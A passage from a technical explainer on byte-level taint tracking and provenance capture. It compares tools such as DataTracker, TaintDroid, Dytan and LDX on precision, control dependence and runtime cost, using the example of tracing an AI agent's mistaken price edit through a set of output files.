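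A more detailed tag is a set of pairs, each recording a file and the offset (position) of a byte within it. *Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Stamatogiannakis, Groth and Bos, 2014) describes the use of such tags in DataTracker, a provenance tool built on Pin and a modified libdft. Each pair takes 64 bits, with 32 bits for the file and 32 for the offset, so it can identify any byte in a file of up to 4 GB.

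For a process with 100 MB of memory, the tags alone would need roughly this much space if every byte had one:

| Tag on each byte | Extra memory | What the tag identifies |
|---|---|---|
| one bit | 12.5 MB | whether the byte came from the chosen source |
| bitset for 3 files | 37.5 MB | which of the 3 files it came from |
| bitset for 1,000 files | 12.5 GB | which of the 1,000 files it came from |
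| one file-and-offset pair | 800 MB | which byte of which file it came from |

The last row assumes that the program only copies data, but arithmetic makes the sets grow. If a program adds up 1,000 prices of three digits each, a byte of the total that depends on every digit needs 3,000 pairs, or 24,000 bytes of tag. The software that stores the sets needs additional memory.

In *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture* (2016), Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues replaced DataTracker's pairs with bitsets because the standard C++ implementation of sets was very inefficient. They described tracking every input byte individually at a reasonable speed as an open problem. The stevens-s3lab version of libdft stores its tags in a binary decision diagram, which saves space by storing the common parts of overlapping sets only once.

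In *PROV2R*, Stamatogiannakis and colleagues' tracker also attaches sets of numbers, but it tags only one input file per run, so the numbers can be plain offsets that don't identify the file. Tracking three input files therefore requires three passes over the same execution.

One bit is often enough to trace an agent's bad edit. If the investigator knows before the tracker runs that the 120 is wrong, the tracker can tag only those three digits. But if the agent made 51 edits and nobody yet knows which one was bad, a shared bit wouldn't distinguish them, and neither does Agent-Warden's tag. File-and-offset pairs let the investigator choose an edit after the run, by looking for output bytes whose tags include the position of the bad price.

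### The records DataTracker produces

DataTracker runs on unmodified programs. When a process opens a file, DataTracker gives the file a number that never repeats within a session. It doesn't rely on file descriptors, the small numbers the operating system uses to identify open files, because the system reuses them. A process might read the prices through descriptor 3, close the file, and then open the staff list as descriptor 3 while the prices are still in memory. DataTracker's own numbers keep the two files distinct.

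If a read from file *f*, starting at offset *o*, puts *n* bytes in a buffer at address *b*, DataTracker sets

***T*(*b* + *i*) = {(*f*, *o* + *i*)} for *i* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1**

Unlike Agent-Warden, it also tags files that a process maps into memory instead of reading. To reduce overhead, it skips files that seem unlikely to reach the output, such as shared libraries and icons. That works well for tracing documents, but would miss the effects of an agent's bad edit to a skipped file.

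At each `write`, DataTracker combines tagged bytes into two kinds of range, because logging every byte separately would produce enormous logs. A sequence range records that a run of consecutive input bytes appears in the same order in the output. If the report process copies 2,000 bytes of notes, one record can link bytes 0–1,999 of `summary.txt` to bytes 0–1,999 of `notes.txt`. A repetition range records that a run of output bytes all have the same tag, as when a program repeats one input character across a line.

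A converter then turns the records into PROV, a standard format for provenance. PROV has separate relations for a process using a file and an output being derived from a file, so the graph can show that the report process read `prices.csv` without implying that the rota came from it. In the 2016 version, byte ranges are also nodes in the graph. Edges link each range to the file that contains it, and output ranges to the inputs they came from.

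The 2014 tests used small programs whose correct provenance was easy to work out. One program, `upcase`, converted several files to capitals and wrote a separate output for each. For *N* input files, a process-file graph would have *N* × *N* derivation edges, while DataTracker produced only the *N* correct ones. The conversion adds a constant to each lower-case letter, so the tags survive it.

In another test, a user loaded three files in `vim`, deleted the text of one, typed the word "cool" and saved the result. DataTracker did not link the result to the deleted text, and it traced the typed word to the terminal. For simple Python scripts, it identified the right files but got some byte ranges wrong.

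A fourth program searched four of Aesop's fables for the word "lion" and printed the matching lines. Only two of the fables contained the word, and DataTracker linked the output to those two. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues count this as an improvement over systems that would have linked it to all four. By the counterfactual definition, though, the output also depends on the other two, because adding the word "lion" to either would have added a line to the output. DataTracker correctly identified where the printed text came from, but not everything that could have changed the output.

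*PROV2R* keeps a log with one entry for each output byte. In one case, a user called Alice edited a link in a web page. The log showed tagged bytes up to position 36,683, then 17 untagged bytes, `data_lineage.html`, followed by more tagged bytes, so her edit can be located without comparing the old and new pages. The line breaks were also untagged because `vim` writes new ones each time it saves a file.

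### Keeping tags when data leaves a process

Shadow memory disappears when the process ends. Suppose the report process writes `invoice.pdf` and exits, and an accounts program reads the invoice the next day. If nothing saved the tags, the accounts program receives untagged bytes, and the bad price can't be tracked beyond the invoice.

One remedy is to join the logs afterwards. If the first log links the bad price to bytes 300–302 of the invoice, and the second links those bytes to a figure in the accounts, the joined logs connect the price to that figure. This works only if both logs record byte positions and nobody edited the invoice between the two runs.

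A tracker can instead save the tags with the file. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) did this on Android phones using extended attributes, small pieces of information that a file system stores alongside a file. It kept one tag per file, updated that tag when a program wrote tagged data to the file, and applied it to everything a program read from the file.

That preserves the link to the source but not the record of which bytes are affected. Suppose the invoice contains the wrong price and a correct postal address, and a label printer reads only the address. With one tag for the whole invoice, the address label appears to depend on the price.

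A shadow tag file avoids this by storing a tag for each byte in a companion file. With one-bit tags, the companion file would be an eighth the size of the original. Its tags must also stay aligned with the original's bytes. If an untracked program inserts one character at the start of the invoice, every later tag describes the wrong byte.

File systems can also drop the tags. Android's memory cards normally used the FAT format, which doesn't support extended attributes, so Enck and colleagues modified Android to use cards in a different format.

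Pipes and network connections pose the same problem. *Taint-Exchange*, by Zavou, Portokalidis and Keromytis, extends libdft to send the tags along with the data. The sending side puts a header in front of each message, and the receiving side removes it and restores the tags before the program uses the data. The header contains either one bit for each byte of the message, which takes 512 bytes for a 4,096-byte message, or a list of the tagged stretches, each recorded as a starting position and a length. The list is much shorter unless the tagged bytes are widely scattered. With files, Taint-Exchange can only treat the whole file as tainted.

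### One process, several processes or the whole machine

*Capturing Information Flow with Concatenated Dynamic Taint Analysis* (2009) makes the usual distinction between binary instrumentation, which follows data within one process, and system emulators, which can cover a whole computer, including its operating system.

Tools built on instrumentation can follow data beyond a single process with extra work. DataTracker covers a process and its children. When two processes run under libdft and share memory, they can also share the tags for that memory. Taint-Exchange passes tags between processes that communicate through pipes or sockets, even on different machines. But every process the data passes through has to run under the tracker, and the tracker needs code for each kind of channel.

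*PROV2R* runs a complete Linux system inside PANDA, an emulator (a program that imitates a computer's hardware). The tracker adds its rules to the emulated instructions, including the kernel's. If someone types `cat prices.csv | ./make_invoice`, the kernel copies the prices into the pipe and out again, and the tracker copies their tags with them, so it needs no special rule for pipes.

An emulator deals with processor state and memory, in which files and processes are only patterns of bytes. To tag `prices.csv`, the tracker has to identify which bytes came from that file. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues wrote a component that finds the kernel's records of files and processes in the emulated memory. The layout of those records differs between kernels, so someone has to extract it again whenever a new kernel is installed. The emulator also has to track everything the machine does, which makes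 it far too slow for everyday use.

### TaintDroid's mixed granularities

TaintDroid tracked data in units of several sizes to make tracking fast enough for a phone. Enck and colleagues built it to show when apps sent private information, such as a user's location, over the network. At the time, most app code ran in Dalvik, Android's built-in interpreter. Dalvik operates on variables, so TaintDroid could give a number or object field a single tag instead of tagging each byte.

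Each tag had 32 bits, with one bit for each kind of private information. Enck and colleagues used four granularities:

- In app code, each variable had a tag, but an array had only one tag for all its contents.
- System libraries in machine code ran without tracking. When a call returned, TaintDroid gave the result its tags, usually all those on the inputs.
- Each message between apps had one tag.
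- Each file had one tag.

The single tag on an array saved a lot of memory for text, because the characters of a string usually come from the same place. But if a program stored a price in one position of an array and a shift length in another, the shift length would wrongly carry the price's tag when read back.

In their experiments, Enck and colleagues found that message tags caused false positives only when tracking the subscriber number on a phone's SIM card. They also tried byte-level tags for messages. Sending a complete shadow copy would have made the messages 400% larger, so they sent a list of tagged stretches, much as Taint-Exchange does.

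TaintDroid's design did not carry over directly to the runtime that replaced Dalvik in Android 5.0, but its choice of units still illustrates the compromise. Variables inside an app can have different tags, but they lose that distinction once the app saves them in one file.

### The running example

Suppose a byte-level tracker runs the report process and gives each input file a different tag. It uses the basic rules in the table above, following only data that the program copies or computes with. Compression relies on table lookups that can lose tags, so suppose also that the program writes the text of its PDFs uncompressed.

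The prices in `invoice.pdf` have the tag for `prices.csv`. Fixed text such as the word "Invoice" has no tag, because it comes from the program. The names and shifts in `rota.pdf` have only the tag for `staff.csv`, and the copied notes in `summary.txt` have only the tag for `notes.txt`. The tracker therefore reports three of the four real pairs and no false ones:

| | `invoice.pdf` | `rota.pdf` | `summary.txt` |
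|---|---|---|---|
| `prices.csv` | reported | none | missed |
| `staff.csv` | none | reported | none |
| `notes.txt` | none | none | reported |

Byte-level taint tracking misses the link from the prices to the summary because that link is a control dependence. The price determines whether the warning instructions run, but the program copies the warning from its own fixed text, so no rule adds a tag.

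The process-file graph makes the opposite mistakes:

| | Byte-level tracking | Process-file graph |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, input-output pairs | 3/3 = 100% | 4/9 = 44% |
| Recall, input-output pairs | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Precision, contaminated outputs | 1/1 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Recall, contaminated outputs | 1/2 = 50% | 2/2 = 100% |

Byte-level tracking also gives more detail about the invoice than the graph can. If the tracker tags only the three digits that the agent wrote, the tags in `invoice.pdf` mark only the exact places where the wrong price appears. Someone repairing the files could correct those digits and leave the rota alone.

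## Where byte-level tracking misses dependencies or invents them

*Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* describes byte-level taint analysis as free from dependence explosion. That held in the running example, where the tracker reported no false pairs. But it missed the link from the prices to the summary, and the obvious fix can introduce false pairs.

### Control dependence

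The part of the report process that writes the summary might look like this:

```
1  warn = 0
2  for each price p in prices.csv:
3      if p > 100:
4          warn = 1
5  copy notes.txt to summary.txt
6  if warn == 1:
7      add the warning line to summary.txt
```

The agent's price of 120 has the tag P, but the tag goes no further than line 3. Lines 4 and 7 write only a constant and fixed text from the program, which have no tags.

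Line 4 is control dependent on line 3 because the outcome of line 3 determines whether line 4 runs. The result is also called an implicit flow.

Such a flow can carry far more than a yes or no. *Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses* (Bao, Zheng and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Crafty, a chess program that reads the pieces' positions from a line of text. Crafty compares each character with a list of known symbols until it finds a match, then stores a number based on where in the list the match was. The stored board reproduces the text exactly, but every number on it comes from counting and constants. A tracker that follows only data would mark none of the 64 squares as dependent on the input.

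### Following every branch

A tracker can follow branches as well as data. Clause and colleagues built this into Dytan, which keeps a list of active tags while the program runs:

1. At a branch, Dytan adds the tags on the values that decide the branch to the list.
2. Until the two paths rejoin, it adds the active tags to everything the program writes to memory or registers.
3. Where the paths rejoin, it removes that branch's tags from the list.

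Dytan finds where the paths rejoin by analysing the program's code when it loads. It also has to tag the processor's flags register, because an x86 comparison stores its result there and that result determines where the next instruction jumps.

Here is what happens in the summary code, where N marks data from the notes:

| Step | Active tags | Tags on what the step writes |
|---|---|---|
| line 3 finds that 120 > 100 | {P} | none written |
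| line 4 sets `warn` | {P} | {P} |
| line 5 copies the notes | ∅ | {N} |
| line 6 finds that `warn` is 1 | {P} | none written |
| line 7 adds the warning | {P} | {P} |

The warning now has the tag P. The tracker reports all four real pairs and no false ones, so it is exact for this version of the program.

Suppose we change the program slightly so that it uses one page-layout routine if any price has three digits and another if none does. The routines format the invoice differently but print the rota identically. The price decides which branch runs, so everything written under that branch gets the tag P, including every byte of the rota. This is overtainting, because the rota would have been the same with a price of 90.

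Error checks can spread tags even further. Many programs check their input at the start and exit if something is wrong. The exit path and the normal path don't rejoin until the program ends, so the tags from the check stay active for the rest of the run. If the report process checked all three of its input files this way, a tracker that fully followed those branches would report all nine pairs, just as the process-file graph does.

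Those extra pairs are, strictly speaking, dependencies, because the process would have stopped before writing the rota if the agent had entered a word instead of a price. But the agent wrote a valid number, so its write did not contaminate the rota.

#### How much the choice of rules matters

Clause and colleagues tested five sets of rules on Firefox and the compression program gzip. They tagged all of Firefox's network input and gzip's input file, then counted the tagged bytes in memory at the end of each run. Firefox loaded one page in one test and three in another. They averaged each result over ten runs.

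Dytan lost between 20% and almost 45% of the tagged bytes when it ignored control flow, and from about 40% to more than 60% when it ignored the registers that programs use to calculate memory addresses.

Those percentages measure how much the rules change the result, not which result is right. The 100% baseline was the amount of data tagged under the most inclusive rules, such as 1.2 MB for Firefox with one page. Some of those bytes may have been tagged wrongly, and removing their tags would have been an improvement.

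Bao and colleagues came closer to measuring correctness. They took programs from a standard benchmark suite, changed one input value at a time to each of its other possible values, and recorded which output values changed or disappeared. They then compared the results with what three sets of tracking rules reported. These are the averages for the eight programs that did not run out of memory:

| Rules | Reported dependencies that were false | Real dependencies missed |
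|---|---|---|
| data only | 1.2% | 75.1% |
| data and strict branches | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| data and all branches | 44.8% | 0.0% |

A program that parses English sentences gave the most extreme result. The tracker linked the program's output to no inputs when it followed only data flow, but when it followed all branches, it linked each output value to an average of 123 inputs, and 98% of those links were false.

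However, Bao and colleagues counted a dependency as false unless every change to the input changed the output. By that standard, the weak link from the price to the warning line is false. An unknown share of the 44.8% must therefore be weak but real influences of the kind that matter for repair. Bao and colleagues mention a looser test, which would count an input if any change to it ever alters the output, but leave it to future work. The 75.1% is more useful for repair. It is the share of dependencies passing the strict test that data-only tracking missed, and all of those would pass the looser test too.

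### Following only some branches

The middle row of that table shows Bao and colleagues' compromise. They call a branch strict if taking it reveals the exact value that the program compared. Taking the branch `secret == 1000` means the secret is 1,000, whereas taking `secret > 1000` means it could be almost any larger value. Their tracker carries tags only through strict branches, which made up just 9% to 20% of the branches in the programs they analysed.

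In the chessboard example, the pawn on square c7 depends on three characters: a slash that starts a new row, a 2 that skips two empty squares, and a `p` for the pawn. Strict-branch tracking, the compromise, finds exactly those three. Tracking all branches links the pawn to the entire line of text, because the loop that reads the line checks the line's length on every pass.

Even with it, the tracker still misses the warning in the running example. Line 6 is a strict branch, since the warning appears only if `warn` is exactly 1, but line 3 is not, because any price above 100 would have taken the same branch. `warn` therefore has no tag for line 6 to pass on.

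*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) presents another selective method. According to SoS-VO's *Taint Analysis, 2014*, a research overview, it adds tags along targeted control dependences, so that data keeps its tags when a program transforms it through branches. A simple example would be capitalizing letters with a separate branch for each letter. Kwon and colleagues object that methods of this kind look for patterns in the code, so they miss influences that don't fit a pattern. A threshold such as `p > 100` also differs from a conversion, because it discards nearly everything about the price except whether it is above 100.

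Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, compared their own rules, called Conflux, with existing ones on popular real-world programs. Conflux had the highest F1 score on 43 of 48 tests. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

A tracker with a high F1 score may not suit a particular job. In the running example, data-only byte tracking scores higher than the process-file graph on input-output pairs (0.86 versus 0.62) but lower on contaminated outputs (0.67 versus 0.80). F1 also gives false and missed dependencies equal weight, while someone repairing files may care much more about one than the other.

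### Table lookups

A table lookup can lose a tag without any branch. Suppose the report process uses the price to choose a discount from a fixed table, with one entry for each ten pounds. A price of 120 selects entry 12, while 90 would have selected entry 9. Under the basic rules, the wrong discount carries no tag.

Pointer tainting fixes this by adding the tags on an address to whatever the program reads from that address. In the discount example, this gives the right answer if entries 9 and 12 differ. If both contain 5%, the tag is false because the agent's edit didn't change the discount.

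Tags on addresses can also spread through a program's internal records. Suppose a program files products in 64 numbered slots, choosing each product's slot by its price. Each slot holds the address of its first product, and each product holds the address of the next. When the program files the wrongly priced product, the address it writes in the slot gets the tag P. Later the program reads every slot to print an alphabetical list of product names. When it follows the tagged address, both the name it reads there and the address of the next product get the tag. The tag therefore passes down the chain, even though the printed names would have been the same whatever the price.

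Slowinska and Bos argued that pointer tainting's false positives and false negatives were serious and inherent. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replies that many of their objections apply to analysing malware but not to protecting memory from corruption. That defence gives little support for using pointer tainting to trace an agent's mistakes. Protecting memory mostly means checking whether outside data has ended up somewhere dangerous, such as in the address of the next instruction, whereas tracing a bad edit means following ordinary data wherever it goes, which is more like watching what a malicious program does with a password.

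### Compression, encryption and hashing

Some programs mix their input so thoroughly that nearly every output byte depends on nearly every input byte. A cryptographic hash is designed to do this, so changing one digit in a file changes the whole checksum. Tagging every byte of the checksum with every byte of the file would then be correct, but with DataTracker's 64-bit pairs, a 32-byte checksum of a 1 MB file would need about 256 MB of tags.

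Compression can have a similar effect. When Bao and colleagues changed any single input value to gzip or bzip2, almost every output value changed. Data-only tracking missed 11% of the dependencies in gzip and 91% in bzip2.

If a tracker does catch all of those dependencies, it runs into the opposite problem when another program unpacks the data. Cipher block chaining, a common way to encrypt files, shows why. The program divides the file into blocks *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and combines each with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

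***C*ᵢ = *E*(*M*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁)**

Here *E* is the encryption step and ⊕ is exclusive-or. Each encrypted block depends on its own original block and on every block before it, so its tags should be *T*(*M*₁) ∪ … ∪ *T*(*M*ᵢ). To decrypt the file, a program reverses the calculation:

***M*ᵢ = *D*(*C*ᵢ) ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁**

Decryption recovers the original block, which does not depend on the earlier ones. But the rule for arithmetic keeps the tags from both *C*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ₋₁, so the decrypted block has the tags of every earlier block. For a file of *n* blocks, the tracker reports *n*(*n* + 1)/2 dependencies between original and decrypted blocks, of which only *n* are real. The precision is 2/(*n* + 1), or 0.2% for 1,000 blocks. A process-file graph has the same precision for a program that converts 1,000 files one after another.

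Suppose a nightly backup encrypts the price list and then the staff list as one archive. The agent's wrong price changes the part of the archive that holds the staff list. When someone restores the backup, the staff list is exactly as it was before, but every byte of it has the tag P. Language models also mix their input heavily when they rewrite text.

### Influence through absence

Suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake and changes a correct price of 120 to 90. The summary is now missing a warning line it should have, and a tracker can't tag the missing line because it has no bytes.

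Following branches as described above misses the effect of a skipped write, because the tracker adds tags only when the program writes something. With a price of 90, line 4 never runs, so `warn` keeps its old value of 0 and gets no tag. Clause and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work. If one side of a branch assigns a variable, the tracker treats the other side as assigning that variable to itself. When the program skips line 4, the tracker acts as if the program had run `warn = warn`, which gives `warn` the tag P.

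The tracker still has no warning text to tag. It could tag the summary's length instead, since one more line would have made the file longer, but an investigator who looks only at the tags on the file's bytes would miss the length tag.

The remedy can also add false tags. Suppose each of 1,000 prices has its own tag, and one price is 120 while the rest are below 100. The program skips line 4 for each of the other 999 prices, so the remedy adds all their tags to `warn`. But changing any one of them would not change `warn`, because the 120 triggers the warning anyway.

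It is also hard to identify everything a program might have done on another path. Dytan's implementation handles only memory locations it can identify before the program runs. In tests on the compiler gcc, Bao and colleagues found that even tracking all branches missed some influences through early exits. The compiler stops if it can't open its input file, so everything it writes after that check depends on the file's name. Their analysis missed this dependence because it covered one source file at a time and did not connect the check in one file to the work in the others.

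An agent's write can stop a program from creating a file. If a payroll program writes one payslip for each line of the staff list and the agent deletes a line, the program never writes that employee's payslip. A process-file graph has no node for the missing payslip, and a byte-level tracker has no bytes to tag. Running payroll again with the line restored would produce the payslip.

### Precise taint logic

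Even without branches or lookups, the ordinary rule for combining tags can invent a dependency. If a program calculates an invoice by multiplying the price by a quantity of 0, the result is 0 whatever the price, but it still gets the price's tag.

Engineers who track information through computer chips have a stricter rule for such cases. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, explain it with an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Call the inputs *a* and *b*, and let *a*ᵗ and *b*ᵗ be 1 if they have a tag. The simple rule tags the output if either input has a tag:

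***y*ᵗ = *a*ᵗ ∨ *b*ᵗ**

The precise rule tags the output only if changing the tagged inputs could change it:

***y*ᵗ = (*a*ᵗ ∧ *b*ᵗ) ∨ (*a*ᵗ ∧ *b*) ∨ (*a* ∧ *b*ᵗ)**

If only *a* has a tag, the result depends on the value of *b*:

| *b* | Output | Can changing *a* change it? | Simple rule | Precise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 0 | no | tagged | not tagged |
| 1 | same as *a* | yes | tagged | tagged |

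The precise rule uses the data as well as the tags, and takes five operations instead of one. Rules for larger operations are more complicated. In an addition, for instance, changing one bit can affect the bits to its left, but how far the change carries depends on the other bits.

Fan and colleagues measured how much precise taint tracking enlarges RISC-V processor designs and slows their simulation. The largest design grew to 5.81 times its original size, and its simulation became 143.72 times slower. Their system, CEGAR-T, starts with simple rules and makes them more precise only where that removes a false alarm. Across all the processors, this cut the average slowdown from 34.65× to 1.79×, with no more false alarms than the precise rules.

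CEGAR-T can save that much because the engineers decide beforehand which source and sink matter, then tune one design for them. An investigator tracing an agent's edit may have to follow it through dozens of programs, and may not know in advance which outputs matter.

Making every operation precise still doesn't make the whole calculation exact. Fan and colleagues give an example with three AND gates:

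- *a* = *c* ∧ *d*
- *b* = (not *c*) ∧ *d*
- *y* = *a* ∧ *b*

Only *c* is tagged. When *c* is 0 and *d* is 1, changing *c* would change both *a* and *b*, so both correctly get tags. The last gate then tags *y*, because both its inputs are tagged and its rule treats them as if they could change independently. But *c* and "not *c*" can never both be 1, so *y* is always 0.

Ordinary programs also create false dependencies. If a program adds a delivery charge of 5 to a price and later subtracts the price, the result is always 5, but it still carries the price's tag. The special rule for `xor eax, eax` handles a single instruction that cancels its own input, but it does not help when the cancellation takes several instructions, as it does when a program decrypts a file.

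To detect such cases, a tracker has to consider the whole calculation. Fan and colleagues do this by comparing two copies of a circuit. One copy repeats the recorded run, while a solver searches for values of the tagged inputs that would make the other produce a different output. If none exist, the tag was false. They use this check only when the precise rules still report a flow, because it generally takes more computation. A program may execute billions of instructions, and searching every possible input through all of them would rarely be practical. But someone repairing an agent's edit needs to compare only two prices, the 120 that the agent wrote and the 90 that was there before.

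### Running the program twice

Kwon and colleagues' LDX runs two copies of a program side by side, one with a changed input, and compares what they write. This counterfactual test doesn't trace how the input influences the output, so it works the same whether the influence passes through a copy, a branch, a table or a missing line.

The main difficulty is keeping the two runs aligned. In one of Kwon and colleagues' examples, a program calculates an employee's pay rise and sends it over the network. It makes two system calls for an ordinary employee and four for a manager. If the original run handles an ordinary employee and the second run treats the same person as a manager, the runs make different calls for a while, and comparing the third call in each would be meaningless.

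LDX solves this with a counter that increases at each system call. When it compiles the program, it computes the largest number of calls on any path between a branch and the point where the paths rejoin, then adds the difference to the counter on shorter paths. Here it adds 2 on the staff path, so both runs have the same count when they reach the code that sends the pay rise. A run that gets ahead waits for the other. LDX then compares the two messages and finds different amounts, even though the job title was never copied into either.

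An earlier system, TightLip, often stopped and reported a leak when the two runs made different system calls. Kwon and colleagues tested LDX and TightLip on 12 programs, using one input change that affected the output and one that altered only the system calls. LDX distinguished the two changes in every program, while TightLip reported a leak for both.

They also compared LDX with two taint trackers on 22 programs, counting the output points and other sensitive operations that each system linked to the chosen inputs:

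| System | Linked points |
|---|---|
| LDX | 340 |
| Taintgrind | 107 |
| libdft | 68 |

Kwon and colleagues checked the 340 and found no false ones. Most of the gap comes from control dependence. In gcc, for example, a setting decides whether the compiler includes a block of code. The compiler compares the setting with 0 and stores only the outcome, so both trackers missed the dependence on the setting. libdft also mishandled some library calls, which is why it found fewer than Taintgrind. The trackers did much better on six programs with known security holes, where Taintgrind found everything that LDX did.

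LDX increased running time by 6.08% on average when the second copy had its own processor. Kwon, Wang and colleagues (2018), who built a later system on LDX, describe the doubled processor time and memory as a drawback.

LDX also needs the program's source code. For Firefox, Kwon and colleagues could prepare only parts of the browser, because their tools failed on the whole program. Two copies can differ for reasons unrelated to the changed input, such as threads running in a different order. Across 100 runs of each of five multithreaded programs, the number of linked points stayed the same for three, varied between 350 and 353 for a video encoder, and varied between 813 and 834 for a download program. LDX can also miss influences, including those that affect only how long a program takes or when it last opened a file.

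#### Choosing what to change

LDX normally changes each input value by one. That suits its purpose of finding strong causes, but would fail on the warning line:

| Price in the second run | `invoice.pdf` | `rota.pdf` | `summary.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 or 121 | different | same | same |
| 90 | different | same | different |

Someone repairing an agent's edit should therefore restore the original value rather than try a nearby one. With a price of 90, the comparison identifies both contaminated outputs and shows that the rota is uncontaminated. Neither the process-file graph nor data-only byte tracking did both. People usually discover mistakes after the program has finished, so the investigator needs a way to repeat the run.

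Testing edits one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the agent wrongly raised two prices, one to 120 and the other to 150. Restoring either price alone leaves the warning in place, because the other still exceeds 100. An investigator who tested each edit separately would conclude that neither affected the summary, but restoring both prices together removes the warning. An investigator who wants to undo a group of edits should test them together first, and then test smaller groups only to find out which edits had which effects.

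## What each kind of tracking costs in running time

A tracker usually shares a processor and memory with the program it follows, so the program takes longer to run. The slowdown is the run time with tracking divided by the run time without it. Many papers instead report overhead, which is the extra time as a percentage of the run time without tracking. An overhead of 9% is a slowdown of 1.09×, and an overhead of 547% is a slowdown of 6.47×.

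### Where the time goes

A system-call logger adds work only when the program makes a system call. If a program makes *S* calls and logging each one takes *c* seconds, then:

**extra time = *c* × *S***

A process-file provenance graph adds work only when the program makes a system call, so computation between calls adds no tracking time. A byte-level tracker adds work to almost every instruction that moves or combines data, so its extra time grows with the amount of computation.

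With one-bit tags, libdft turns the one-byte store `total ← A` from the six-instruction example into two stores, a load and several arithmetic operations. Besides storing the byte, it has to divide the address by eight, load the tags at that point in shadow memory, clear the old bit, shift the register's tag into position, combine it with the loaded tags and store the result.

Those steps need registers, which the program is already using. Kemerlis and colleagues explain that Pin therefore has to save the program's values to memory and restore them afterward. If the added code contains a branch or exceeds about 20 instructions, Pin also has to call it as a separate function, which takes even longer. For this reason, they wrote libdft's tag updates without branches. This change and faster access to the register tags together cut running time by about 30% on a standard set of benchmark programs.

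libdft does all this work whether or not the data has tags. Tagging only the three digits that the agent wrote would make the results easier to read, but the program would run no faster than if every input byte had a tag.

Translating the program takes time even if the tool adds no tracking code. Llorente-Vazquez, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Dynamic Binary Instrumentation Techniques*, ran benchmark programs under Pin with nothing added, and some took up to 12 times as long. The compiler gcc slowed down especially badly because it contains a lot of code and ran only briefly, so Pin had little chance to reuse its translations.

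Shadow memory also competes with the program's own data for the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Long, Sha and colleagues (2025) point out in *HALF* that each of the program's memory accesses comes with a second access to fetch or update a tag. They say this doubles the pressure on the cache and on the table the processor uses to look up memory addresses.

Larger tags take longer to process. Combining two bitsets for 1,000 files takes 16 "or" operations on a 64-bit machine instead of one, and the processor also has to load and store the longer tags. If the tags are sets of file-and-offset pairs, the tracker has to merge two lists, which takes longer as the lists grow.

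### The 2016 UnixBench comparison

Stamatogiannakis and colleagues compared three kinds of tracking on one machine with a 2.3 GHz Intel Xeon processor and 1 GB of memory. For coarse logging they used strace, a standard Linux tool that lists a program's system calls. For byte-level tracking they used the bitset version of DataTracker. The third tool, LLVMTrace, logs the start and end of each function. It needs the program's source code because the compiler adds the logging.

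They ran UnixBench, a set of small tests that repeat basic operations as fast as possible. Here are the speeds, with slowdowns in brackets:

| Test | No tracking | strace | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file, 256-byte buffer (KB/s) | 120,115 | 3,304 (36×) | 91,354 (1.3×) | 3,625 (33×) |
| Copy a file, 1,024-byte buffer (KB/s) | 352,158 | 13,133 (27×) | 397,054 (0.9×) | 7,737 (46×) |
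| Copy a file, 4,096-byte buffer (KB/s) | 885,101 | 50,492 (18×) | 954,774 (0.9×) | 11,026 (80×) |
| Write to and read from a pipe (per second) | 813,881 | 13,746 (59×) | 711,531 (1.1×) | 27,659 (29×) |
| Pass data between two processes (per second) | 132,217 | 6,538 (20×) | 105,753 (1.3×) | 11,083 (12×) |
| Make a trivial system call (per second) | 1,140,409 | 8,389 (136×) | 695,653 (1.6×) | 17,922 (64×) |
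| Load a new program (per second) | 2,286 | 668 (3.4×) | 1,817 (1.3×) | 0.8 (2,857×) |
| Create and end a process (per second) | 7,526 | 3,230 (2.3×) | 1.4 (5,376×) | 12.2 (617×) |
| Run a shell script (per minute) | 3,816 | 1,220 (3.1×) | 2,291 (1.7×) | 2.6 (1,468×) |
| Run eight shell scripts at once (per minute) | 491 | 166 (3.0×) | 481 (1.0×) | 0.3 (1,637×) |

LLVMTrace was the fastest of the three on every test except process creation, where it slowed almost to a halt. Its version of UnixBench came from a different compiler than the one used for strace and DataTracker. That could explain why it scored slightly below 1× on two copying tests, so those results don't show that logging speeds up copying.

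#### Fixed costs and costs per byte

To copy one buffer, a program makes one `read` call and one `write` call. Dividing the buffer size by the copying speed gives the time for each pair of calls, in microseconds (µs):

| Buffer | No tracking | strace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 2.1 µs | 75.7 µs | 69.0 µs |
| 1,024 bytes | 2.8 µs | 76.1 µs | 129.2 µs |
| 4,096 bytes | 4.5 µs | 79.2 µs | 362.8 µs |

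strace adds about 74 µs to each pair, or 37 µs per call, whatever the buffer size. A larger buffer spreads that cost over more bytes, which is why strace's slowdown fell from 36× to 18×.

DataTracker's times closely fit a straight line, where *n* is the number of bytes in the buffer:

**time per buffer ≈ 50 µs + 0.076 µs × *n***

The second term dominates for large buffers. Stamatogiannakis and colleagues explain that DataTracker must update and log each byte's tag separately, so it gains little when a program moves many bytes at once. On these figures, it could copy at most about 13,000 KB per second on that machine, however large the buffer. For buffers smaller than roughly 350 bytes, the fixed term matters more and DataTracker is faster than strace.

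That fixed overhead also explains why strace did worse on pipes. strace runs as a separate process and stops the program twice for each system call, once to inspect the call's arguments and once to inspect its result. At each stop, the machine switches from one process to the other and back. DataTracker's code runs inside the program, so it needs no such switch. strace's stops slow the pipe test especially because the test does almost nothing except make system calls.

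Llorente-Vazquez and colleagues found the same trade-off with breakpoints, which a debugger uses to stop a program at a chosen instruction. A breakpoint adds no running time until the program reaches it and has to switch to the debugger. Pin was faster than breakpoints once a program hit about 100 of them per 100 million instructions. Stopping after every instruction was more than 100,000 times slower than tracing each instruction with Pin, which is why byte-level trackers put their code inside the program.

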